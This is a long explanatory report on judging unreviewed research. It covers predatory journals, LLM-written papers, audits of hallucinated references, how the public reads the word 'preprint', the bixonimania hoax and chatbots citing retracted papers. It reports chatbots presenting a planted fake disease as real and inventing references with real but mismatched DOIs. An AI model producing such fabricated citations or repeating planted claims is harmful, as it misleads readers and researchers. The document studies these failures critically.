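Journals in poorer countries may suffer most from being wrongly labelled predatory. In the study by Shamseer and colleagues, 75 per cent of the predatory journals that gave an address were in low-income or lower-middle-income countries, compared with 20 per cent of the open-access journals and none of the subscription ones. Several of the warning signs could reflect a lack of money. An honest journal run by two academics in Nigeria or Nepal might use a Gmail address, take submissions by email, charge very little and have clumsy English on its homepage. It also can't join DOAJ or COPE until it has operated for a year. Paul Ginsparg of arXiv called Beall's work extremely valuable but Beall himself "a little bit too trigger-happy".

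A journal that can't afford a submission system can still be honest about its editors, impact factor and peer review. Cabells tries to distinguish dishonesty from lack of money by grading each breach as severe, moderate or minor, according to the University of Graz's *Cabells International Predatory Reports*. A journal's location is a poor substitute for evidence of such breaches. In Bohannon's experiment, 64 of the 79 journals in India that reached a decision accepted the fake paper, but so did 29 of the 55 in the United States. Some publishers also lie about where they are. The *American Journal of Medical and Dental Sciences*, which accepted the paper, operated from Pakistan.

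Not every case is that clear, and the Ottawa group put the burden of proof on the journal. This is reasonable advice for authors, who can usually submit somewhere else. It is harsher on a good paper that has already appeared in an obscure journal, because its author can't make the journal publish its reviewers' reports. A reader who can't tell whether the journal reviewed the paper can treat it as a preprint, which may well be correct even without peer review.

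## Papers and references written by language models

A reader who can't tell whether anyone reviewed a paper can still look at the paper itself. Fluent prose, a plausible methods section and sixty relevant references used to take an author weeks of work and some knowledge of the field. Weak authors found these harder to produce than strong authors did, so they were some evidence of an author's ability, like education in Spence's model, although they never proved that the findings were right. A language model can now produce all three in minutes for anybody.

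### What good writing used to show

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether complex, professional-sounding prose is still a sign of good research. They examined about 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect a model's help, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the word frequencies with those of the originals, and looked for the same pattern in newer abstracts. They scored complexity with a standard readability formula based on sentence and word length. As a stand-in for quality, they checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

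Among papers with no sign of a language model's help, the more complex ones were more likely to get published, but the reverse was true of papers that showed signs of it. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 followed the same pattern.

Complex prose was therefore a weak sign of higher quality in one group of papers and of lower quality in the other. A reader who doesn't know which group a paper belongs to can't learn much from its style.

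The study doesn't show that the models caused this. Authors with little to say may have been more likely to use them, and reviewers may have marked down anything that sounded like ChatGPT, regardless of its content. The data also come from before today's much stronger models.

After authors started using language models, they posted 36 per cent more papers on arXiv, and 60 per cent more on SSRN, than similar authors who didn't. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names, many of whom presumably write in a second language. Some of this change is welcome, because clumsy English was always a poor reason to doubt their results. But Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge papers by the writing will rely on the author's reputation and institution, which would hurt many of the same people.

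### Careless papers on Google Scholar

Some authors don't read what the model wrote. For *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (2024), Haider, Söderström and colleagues searched for two stock phrases from ChatGPT's replies, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data". They read the 227 papers they found, and in 88 the use of the model was legitimate or declared. In the other 139, the authors seemed to have used it without saying so.

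| Where the 139 papers sat | Computing | Environment | Health | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed journals | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| Non-indexed journals | 18 | 18 | 13 | 40 | 89 |
| Student papers | 4 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| Working papers | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 32 | 27 | 20 | 60 | 139 |

Indexed journals here are those listed in Scopus, Web of Science, DOAJ or a Norwegian register of scientific journals, so somebody had vetted them. Nineteen of the papers appeared in such journals with a chatbot's stock phrase still in the text. It's hard to believe that a reviewer read those passages carefully.

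Most of the papers existed in several copies. Haider and colleagues searched by title and found the 20 health papers at 46 web addresses and the 27 environment papers at 56. ResearchGate had the most copies. If a journal retracts one of these papers, the copies will probably stay online with no warning on them, and Google Scholar may keep listing them.

Computing, the environment and health made up 57 per cent of the sample, and Haider and colleagues consider these subjects attractive to people who want to influence policy. They coined the term "evidence hacking" for coordinated, malicious manipulation of the evidence a society relies on. For example, someone might post dozens of fake studies about a pesticide so that anyone who searches for it finds apparent scientific support. Retracting such papers could backfire, because people who already distrust scientists may take a retraction as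 proof of a cover-up.

The sample contains no demonstrated case of evidence hacking, and it probably couldn't, because anyone running a serious campaign would delete the chatbot's phrases first. The 139 papers also don't show how common undeclared machine writing was in 2024, since the search could find only papers whose authors hadn't checked their own text.

### Counting invented references

References are easier to check in bulk than prose, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Their software searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for each cited title. A language model then set aside references to non-academic works, and the software searched Google Scholar for the remaining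 titles.

Some genuine references always fail a database search, because of a typing error or because no database lists the work. The share that failed was steady until late 2022 and then rose. Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier share as the normal error rate and counted only the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central and 1.91 per cent on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. This method estimates the number of hallucinated references but cannot identify individual ones.

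Most affected papers had only a few bad references among many good ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with no match for up to a tenth of their references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with no match for at least half rose by 0.1 points. The authors tended to work alone or in small teams and to have published little before.

Later checks removed few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 per cent of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't routinely check reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions later published in journals, where 85 per cent of the hallucinated references remained. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had fewer hallucinated references and the least influential tenth had more. Among the journals in between, influence made no consistent difference.

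CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a letter in *The Lancet* for which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked 97.1 million references that carried an identifier. They looked up the record behind each identifier and compared its title with the cited one. When the two differed, they searched four databases for the cited title. They found no trace of 4,046 works, which were cited in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had such a reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

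The system was correct for 91 per cent of the references it flagged as fabricated, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 are real. The team didn't measure how many fabricated references the system missed, and the team excluded references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out.

These two audits are hard to reconcile. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone, about twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years. The most likely reason is that Topaz's team never checked most invented references, because they seldom have a PubMed identifier. But Zhao's estimate could also include genuine works, for instance if authors now cite more new preprints that aren't in the databases yet. Topaz's figure of one paper in 277 is therefore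 probably too low, and Zhao's 146,932 is a rough estimate.

*The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports a smaller study for *Nature*. The company Grounded AI ran its software on about 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, and journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist in 65 of them. In 22 the suspicious references were genuine, and in 13 the journalists couldn't tell. If none of the other publications had invented references, the rate would be 1.6 per cent. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the 7 million or so scholarly publications of 2025 would contain invented references.

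AI researchers do no better at avoiding invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counts 275 papers with hallucinated references at three language-technology conferences in 2025, up from 20 the year before. Estimates for NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, differ widely. The company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted in 2025, had people verify what its software flagged, and reported 53 papers with invented references, or about 1 per cent. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, report that about 5 per cent of papers had at least two. Their count includes real titles with badly wrong author lists, which probably explains part of the gap.

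False alarms may explain some of the rest. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free checking tools, including the RefChecker software used in *Phantom References*, on 104 references they had verified by hand. Of these, 71 were correct and 33 were invented or otherwise faulty. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Faulty references flagged (of 33) | Correct references flagged (of 71) | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
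|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.9 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 2.2 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 1.0 |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 |

A flag from most of these tools only doubles the odds that a reference is faulty, and a flag from HalRef didn't change the odds in this test. A pass can be much stronger evidence. RefChecker passed 35 of the 71 correct references and only one of the 33 faulty ones, so a pass from it multiplies the odds that a reference is correct by about 16. The test used only three documents, so these numbers could easily change. *Phantom References* also applies a stricter definition and an extra web search, so its error rate should be lower than the table suggests.

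İlter explains in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) how automated audits can go badly wrong. The preprint's first version, from January, reported that 17 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader's question, İlter checked again and found errors in how the software had read the citations from PDFs. Missing spaces had joined DOIs to the text that followed, and the software had mistaken parts of tables for references. It had extracted nothing from 16 of the papers.

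İlter went back to the authors' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 per cent. None of them was among the 939 citations that the first version had called phantoms. That version, which was unreviewed, had been on arXiv for ten months with a working DOI and a figure more than a hundred times too high.

### Real DOIs on invented references

When a model answers from memory, it writes a DOI the same way it writes a sentence, by producing a likely string of characters. It often gets the prefix and the journal's usual pattern right. Many journals number their articles in sequence, so a plausible guess may well match a different article. The same thing happens with arXiv numbers, which consist of a year, a month and a running count.

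In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) measured how often GPT-4o invents references. In June 2025 they asked it for six short literature reviews on mental disorders and checked all 176 references. The model had invented 35 of them and supplied DOIs for 33 of those. Twelve of these DOIs didn't work, but the other 21 (64 per cent) led to real, unrelated articles, so a reader who checked only whether the links worked would have accepted them.

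This rate comes from one model on a few topics and will differ elsewhere. GPT-4o invented 6 per cent of its references on depression, which has an enormous literature, but 29 per cent on body dysmorphic disorder, which has a small one. Of the 135 genuine references that should have had a DOI, 51 had a wrong one, so a mismatched DOI doesn't prove that the cited work is invented.

Mismatched identifiers turn up in accepted papers too. Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 invented references that GPTZero found at NeurIPS in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*. A real identifier belonging to another paper was the main problem in 4 cases and a secondary one in 29. Ansari sorted the references alone, and some categories overlap, so these figures are approximate.

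One of the 100 references credits a machine learning paper to five people, including Dan Hendrycks, a well-known AI safety researcher. Its arXiv number leads to a real paper with a different title and different authors. Another reference lists a 2023 article by "N. Nanda", probably Neel Nanda, who studies how neural networks work internally. The article sounds plausible but doesn't exist. Familiar names can make a reviewer less likely to check a reference.

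Readers can catch most mismatches by comparing the title and authors on the landing page with those in the reference. Errors are harder to recognize as fabrication when the model has distorted a real paper. Two of İlter's 13 cases had the correct arXiv number for the paper they resembled, but with invented authors and an altered title, which a hurried reader might mistake for sloppy typing.

Every fake reference that Topaz's team found carried a working identifier. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* suggested that software at the publishers or PubMed Central had added many of these identifiers by matching each reference to the nearest real article. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it's plausible, since few journals ask authors for PubMed numbers.

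Searching for the title instead can also mislead because hallucinated works, like the unwritten papers that Ibrahim and colleagues planted, can get their own entries in Google Scholar. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. As more papers repeat an invented reference, a quick search is more likely to seem to confirm it.

### Fabricated, careless and sound

Fabricated papers, careless papers and papers written with AI are different problems, though people often treat them as one. A paper is fabricated if its experiments never took place or its data are invented, as with the papers by non-existent authors on Zenodo. Topaz's team also found signs of fabrication in 11 papers that one surgical journal published in 2025. The papers had the same two core authors and contained 15 invented references on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria. The team thinks they may come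 from a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts.

Carelessness seems to be much more common. Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who hunts for fabricated papers, that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The reference garbled the title of one of his preprints, named *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that didn't lead to the preprint. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that it had been included by mistake during drafting. The journal corrected the reference, and the author said the paper's conclusions didn't depend on it.

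In Topaz's audit, 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that many were probably honest mistakes. In a survey of 97 researchers for *GhostCite*, 41.5 per cent said they copied ready-made reference entries without checking them, according to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University.

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, who used to edit medical journals, think a journal should retract any paper with an invented reference, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. David Resnik, who studies research integrity, thinks whether to retract depends on what the reference was for.

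Resnik's view is more useful to a reader. An invented reference is strong evidence that nobody checked the reference list, and a reason to wonder what else went unchecked. If the reference supports a passing remark in the introduction, the experiment may still be fine, but in a review article the references are effectively the data. One paper in the audit had 30 references, 18 of them apparently invented, which leaves little reason to believe its conclusions.

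The third possibility is sound work done with AI, which is now common. In a survey that Linardon and colleagues cite, nearly 70 per cent of mental health scientists said they used ChatGPT for research tasks such as writing and coding. İlter's correction is an example from AI safety. Claude helped prepare the verdicts on the doubtful references, and İlter reviewed them and described this process in the preprint. The corrected figure is far more believable than the original because İlter published the verdict on every reference for anyone to check.

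AI systems now also produce correct and important results of their own, including mathematical proofs, so machine authorship alone doesn't show that a paper is wrong. Even a chatbot's stock phrase left in the text is an imperfect warning sign, since 88 of the 227 papers that Haider and colleagues found had used the model legitimately or openly.

Invented references will probably become a less useful warning too, because careless authors can switch to tools that don't produce them. Most invented references come from chatbots that answer without searching for sources. Academic search tools such as Consensus and Undermind first retrieve real papers, and software can then check that each citation matches one of them. Tay checked 100 references from these two tools and found no invented ones, although a few had wrong details.

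A language model can cite a real paper, with the right DOI, for something the paper doesn't say. Human authors have always done this too. Checking titles and identifiers won't reveal the error, so someone has to read the relevant part of the cited paper.

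## How readers, journalists, officials and chatbots treat unreviewed papers

Most people who hear about a new paper never open it. They read a news story or ask a chatbot, and the only credibility markers they may see are the word "study" and a link. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments on how people react to the word "preprint". But nobody seems to have published one that tests whether people believe the same claim more when it has a DOI or appears under a different repository's name. The evidence on the effects of DOIs and repository names is therefore indirect.

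### What readers make of the word "preprint"

*Caution, Preprint!* (Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle, 2022) reports five studies in Germany and the United States that tested whether nonscientists distinguish preprints from journal articles. Participants found the two equally credible unless they were given a brief explanation of the difference, which made them more wary of preprints.

A sentence of explanation in a news story, though easy to add, may not change how readers judge the research. University of Georgia's *What is a preprint* describes an experiment with 415 readers. Some read a story that used the word "preprint" and mentioned the lack of peer review, while others read a version that used the word "study" instead. Both groups rated the research as equally certain. Lab Manager's *People Don’t Know What a Preprint Is. Here’s Why That Matters* reports that when the researchers asked what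 "preprint" meant, 75 per cent of participants gave an answer that showed they didn't really know.

For *Public Understanding of Preprints*, Alice Fleerackers and colleagues collected 1,702 definitions of "preprint" from American adults who had read adapted versions of real news stories. The Publication Plan's *What do the public think of preprints* (2025) reported that only 30 per cent showed some understanding of the term, or 17 per cent with students excluded. Stories that defined the term and explained that the findings lacked peer review improved the students' definitions but did little for the general public's. Even the 17 per cent figure may be too high, because an outside review of the study asked how the results would change under a stricter standard for an accurate definition.

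According to the blog Absolutely Maybe, some participants mistakenly thought a preprint was "complete and credible" information, apparently because they pictured a finished journal article waiting to be printed.

It isn't clear why an explanation worked for Wingen and colleagues but mostly failed in Fleerackers's study. Wingen's participants received the explanation before they read about the research, according to a press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service. Fleerackers's participants saw it inside a news story, where they could easily skip it. The two teams also measured different things, and a reader might become more cautious without being able to define the word afterwards.

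Readers who notice a preprint label don't necessarily trust the findings less. In *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, Wicke (2025) tested stories about vaccine boosters on 837 students and 431 members of the general population. Both groups noticed that the research was a preprint, but this had no direct effect on how much they trusted the article or the scientists, or on whether they wanted a booster. Cautious wording made no difference either.

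Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues (2025), in *Using Preprint Sources in Science News*, also found no overall effect of disclosing that a COVID-19 study was a preprint. Among people who noticed the disclosure, however, it seemed to raise credibility. Ratcliff (2024) cites a review which found that people usually react neutrally or favourably when a source admits that its evidence is preliminary. They may reward the honesty, though it doesn't improve the research. The result for people who noticed the disclosure is weaker than the others, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw a disclosure but couldn't control who noticed it, and attentive readers may differ from the rest in other ways.

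A large drop in trust would be an overreaction anyway, because most preprints later appear in peer-reviewed journals, as Sever reports. infoDOCKET's *Preprints Often Make News. Many People Don't Know What They Are* quotes Fleerackers telling *Science* that "lots of preprints are fine." The more worrying result is that so few people understand the label "preprint". Over half the people in the survey that Jamieson and colleagues reported cared about peer review, but many people who care about it probably can't tell from a news story whether a paper has passed it.

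### When a claim cites scientists

*Misplaced trust* (O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin, 2021) comes closest to testing credibility markers experimentally. It reports four preregistered experiments with 1,991 Americans recruited online. Participants read a story containing false claims about a virus or about genetically modified organisms. One version referred to scientists who had supposedly researched the subject, and the other gave a lay description from activists.

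People who trusted science were more likely to believe the false claims when the story cited scientists. Citing scientists made no difference to people with little trust in science. Warren points out in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest* that this group tended to believe the conspiracy theories either way.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that reminding people of the value of critical evaluation reduced their belief in the false claims, while reminding them of the value of trusting science did not, according to the University of Pennsylvania. Their work is good evidence that the look of science can make a false claim more believable, at least to people who respect science. It doesn't show that a DOI would do the same, because a story about named scientists and their experiments gives readers much more to respond to than a string of digits, which many may not even notice.

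An audience at the Cambridge Festival did no better with live speakers. Four people presented research and the audience voted on who was lying, as two of the organisers recount in Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*. The two honest speakers got the most votes. One had real results that seemed too good to be true, and the other worked in "galactic archaeology", which sounded made up. An actor posing as a climate researcher and a real researcher presenting falsified results got the fewest votes. The event was entertainment with only four speakers, so it proves little, but sensible reasons for doubt led the audience to suspect the wrong people.

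*Credibility of preprints* (Soderberg, Errington and Nosek, 2020) surveyed 3,759 researchers about which cues matter when they judge a preprint. They rated open data and materials highly, along with independent verification of the authors' claims. Information about the authors and the views of other researchers mattered less to them. Very few preprint services displayed the most important cues at the time. The survey recorded what researchers say they value, though, and they may well behave differently when they have many papers to read.

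### What journalists pass on

The Journalist's Resource article *News media outlets vary widely in how they cover preprint studies* describes research by Fleerackers and colleagues on news stories about preprints from the early months of the pandemic. Only about half of the stories they analysed stressed the uncertainty of the research, for example by calling the study preliminary or unreviewed, and outlets rarely did so consistently.

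COVID-19 was an unusual subject, and many journalists were probably more alert to weak evidence than they would be for a story about software. Journalists also use preprints when covering AI. Fleerackers and Ratcliff (2024) give the example of a story about a promising new way to build AI models.

Many journalists in a study reported by Nieman Lab thought it important to label preprints, but admitted that their audience probably wouldn't understand "preprint" or "peer review". They liked preprints partly because they are free to read, unlike many journal articles. Even journalists with an advanced scientific education found preprints difficult to verify.

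Ratcliff and colleagues advise journalists to explain peer review briefly and to warn that the findings may change, but their own results suggest that this will help only a little. The tone of the rest of the story may matter more. The Publication Plan describes another study in which an article's overall framing affected how credible people found the research more than a simple disclosure did. A headline that announces a breakthrough could therefore outweigh a note later in the story that the paper is a preprint.

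### Invented references in government reports

The experiments with lay readers don't show how officials judge papers. Officials may have expert staff, but they also have deadlines. But some government reports contain references that plainly weren't checked.

In 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published the *Education Accord NL*, a ten-year education plan whose recommendations included the ethical use of AI in schools. CBC News reported that at least 15 of the works cited in the plan don't seem to exist. One was a film called *Schoolyard Games*, which the National Film Board of Canada never made. The same reference appears in a University of Victoria style guide as an invented example of how to cite a film.

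A few months earlier, the news site NOTUS had looked up the references in the *MAHA Report*, a White House assessment of children's health, and found seven works that didn't seem to exist. The report listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as an author of one of them, but she told NOTUS she hadn't written it.

In both cases outsiders found the problem by trying to look up the cited works, which the governments could have done before publication. Neither case shows that a reference persuaded an official. Somebody may have settled the conclusions first and then added references, mainly to persuade readers.

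### The disease that didn't exist

The best-known test of how chatbots treat unreviewed papers used an invented eye condition called bixonimania. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, created it to show her students how information gets from the web into a language model's answers, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. In early 2024, her team put two blog posts on Medium and two papers on Preprints.org, describing it as a pink discolouration of the eyelids caused by blue light from screens.

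*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) describes a program that diagnosed bixonimania from photographs with 92 per cent accuracy, and in the next sentence calls this an impressive feat "as this entire paper is made up". *Bixonimania* (2024) reports a randomised trial on "made-up individuals". The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". One paper thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise, and both name the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder, "for its work in advanced trickery".

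Both papers also contain scientific errors that a reader who missed the jokes could have caught. They give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly the range from green to red. The trial includes people with skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has only six types, numbered I to VI. The trial's abstract divides fifty participants between two groups, but its table shows fifty in each.

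Staff at Preprints.org are supposed to reject work without basic scientific content. The site received the machine-learning paper credited to the invented authors Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024) on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online with a DOI the next day, according to the paper's record. The trial went online within two days of submission. Both pages carried a notice that the paper was not peer reviewed.

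Chatbots soon repeated the claims. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that Perplexity's search engine also treated the disease as real.

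Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out the more likely causes and mentioned that she spent a lot of time in front of a screen.

The dates make it hard to say what the preprints contributed. The first blog post appeared in mid-March and the first preprint on 26 April, so some of the chatbots' April answers may have relied on the blog alone. Osmanovic Thunström was surprised that chatbots had picked up both, because she had expected some kind of filter to stop them. But her team didn't invent another disease and describe it only in blog posts, so there is nothing to compare the preprints with. The experiment shows that a DOI and a place on a preprint server didn't prevent the mistake, but not that they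 caused it.

It was also easy to fool chatbots about bixonimania, because a search for the word would have found almost nothing except the team's own pages. A false claim about a well-studied disease would have appeared alongside thousands of true ones. Many claims about AI safety are more like the bixonimania case, since a newly coined term may appear in only one or two papers, all by the same people.

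The hoax then reached *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes. In their discussion, they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cite the fake trial. Nobody involved in the review seems to have opened the reference, whose title includes the words "r-BS design". Osmanovic Thunström thinks this citation made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she doesn't describe a test of it.

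*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* had asked about it. According to the editor's notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editorial staff had lost confidence in the work because of three irrelevant references, including the one to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed. They could reasonably have argued that the measurements of the 250 patients don't depend on that one reference. But a reader who knows that the authors cited a paper they can't have read has some reason to doubt the parts that are harder to check.

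By then the chatbots' answers had become inconsistent. In March 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", and a few days later it described the disease as real. OpenAI replied that its models had become better at providing accurate medical information. Several chatbots corrected their answers after *Nature* published its story on 7 April. These corrections are weak evidence that chatbots can spot a fake, because many web pages by then identified the disease as fake. Preprints.org kept the trial online for almost two years before removing the text on 10 April and putting the word *Withdrawn* in front of the title.

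In May 2026 a widely shared thread about the hoax wrongly claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. As the newsletter aicentral explained, 40 million is OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT gets each day.

### Retracted papers in AI answers

Chatbots have trouble with real papers too when journals have retracted them. *Cureus*'s retraction helps a chatbot's users only if the chatbot takes it into account. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026) reports a test of nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. The papers were the ten most cited on Retraction Watch's list of retracted papers and five of the most recent retractions.

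For each paper, the researchers asked every tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper. Then they asked whether the paper had been retracted, and why. A tool got full marks for a paper only if all five answers were right, and a vague word such as "controversial" in place of "retracted" counted as wrong. They asked every question twice to see whether the answers changed.

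| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Retracted papers in overviews without a warning (of 15) | Questions with inconsistent answers (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

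Companies built the three tools at the bottom specifically for research. Consensus is also one of the two tools in which Tay found no invented references. A tool that retrieves papers from a database can avoid inventing them and still miss that one has been retracted. The researchers suggest that some of these databases don't update often enough to catch new retractions.

Copilot's low number in the middle column doesn't necessarily mean it recognised retractions, because a tool may leave a retracted paper out of an overview simply because it never found the paper. The all-or-nothing scoring penalises a tool that can search for papers but can't answer questions about their status. The last question asked why the paper had been retracted, which revealed the answer to the previous question. The test used free versions from mid-2025, and current models may well do better.

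The test also didn't measure whether the tools distinguish preprints from reviewed articles. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a different weakness. Researchers there asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. All three conditions have links to stem cell treatment, so some of the sources had something to sell. A user who sees links under an answer may not realise that one leads to a clinic's marketing and another to a journal.

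For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues gave people a chatbot's answers to their questions with no citations, one citation or five. Some of the citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even when the citations were random. Because a random citation doesn't support the answer, this is the closest thing to an experiment on a sign of credibility by itself.

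People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Perhaps they found that the sources didn't match the answers, or they checked because they were already suspicious. The researchers couldn't tell which, because people chose whether to check and weren't assigned at random.

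## Why much AI safety research is unreviewed, and what review would add

A "preprint" label is of little use in judging an AI safety paper, since good and bad papers both carry it. Good papers often remain preprints partly because researchers in the field have several ways to reach readers without a journal or a conference.

### Where the findings appear

Technical papers usually go on arXiv. AI companies describe their models in technical reports and their safety tests in system cards, which they release alongside a new model. Research institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute put evaluations on their own websites. Much of the more speculative work appears on LessWrong, a public discussion site about reasoning and AI, or on the Alignment Forum, a related site that restricts who can post. Conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR do review papers, but often months after they appear on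 arXiv.

It's hard to say what share of this work has passed peer review, because the answer depends on whether a long forum post counts as a paper, and a paper's status can change after people have started citing it. The Chinese company DeepSeek posted its paper on the R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and within days other groups were trying to reproduce the results. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September.

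Researchers usually skip review because it is slow. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) cites an estimate that journals can take from six months to two years. By then, the AI model in question may be obsolete. A company that has already released a product also has little reason to wait for review. Suh, Bang and Han add that AI companies use preprints to attract talent and shape public narratives.

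Some authors also have no obvious place to submit their work. *Preprinting in AI Ethics*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, points out that few specialised, high-ranking outlets review research on the ethics of AI. A paper that mixes philosophy with computer science may not suit either a philosophy journal or a machine-learning conference.

The conferences are overloaded as well. ICLR received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 for 2026 and 12,000 for 2025, according to *Explaining the New Policies* from STOC, a theoretical computer science conference with similar problems. About a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review other papers in return.

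### Preprints in AI policy research

Unreviewed claims also enter reviewed papers through citations. Suh and colleagues searched Web of Science for papers from 2015 to 2024 that matched the keywords "AI" and "policy", and counted how many cited at least one arXiv preprint.

| Papers citing an arXiv preprint | 2015 | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.8% | 36.4% | 50.4% | 37.8% |
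| Europe | 4.8% | 21.3% | 40.9% | 38.4% |
| South Korea | 0% | 20.5% | 44.9% | 42.2% |

They link the rise to the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT, but they ran no statistical tests, and the timing doesn't fit very well. The American rate jumped from 8 to 31 per cent in 2018, before either event, and fell in 2020.

The figures probably overstate how much AI policy research depends on unreviewed work. One arXiv reference among sixty is enough for a paper to count, and authors often cite the arXiv version of a paper that a conference has since accepted. The search may also have caught technical papers, because in reinforcement learning a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. The data cover only academic papers. Suh and colleagues say that American federal documents cite preprints while official European Union texts still rely heavily on reviewed work, but they didn't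 count the references in either.

Their study is a preprint, and a careful reviewer might have caught several errors in it. It gives two totals for the European papers, 6,165 and 6,615, while its yearly counts add up to 6,079. The text gives Europe's rate for 2024 as 48.1 per cent, but the counts in the table give 38.4. It also describes the 2021 jump as the largest in the American series, although the 2018 jump was larger. A reader could find these errors with simple arithmetic, and none of them alters the broad finding that citing arXiv has become far more common.

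### Whether forum posts should become papers

Members of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have argued for years about whether to publish more formally. A modest proposal is to put the best posts on arXiv. Google Scholar lists arXiv papers, so people searching for the topic can find them. Machine-learning researchers who would ignore a blog post may read a preprint. Visible citations attract more readers, some of whom also cite the paper.

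These are good reasons to post on arXiv, but they are all about attention. Moving a post there unchanged doesn't make it more likely to be right, though new readers may well trust it more.

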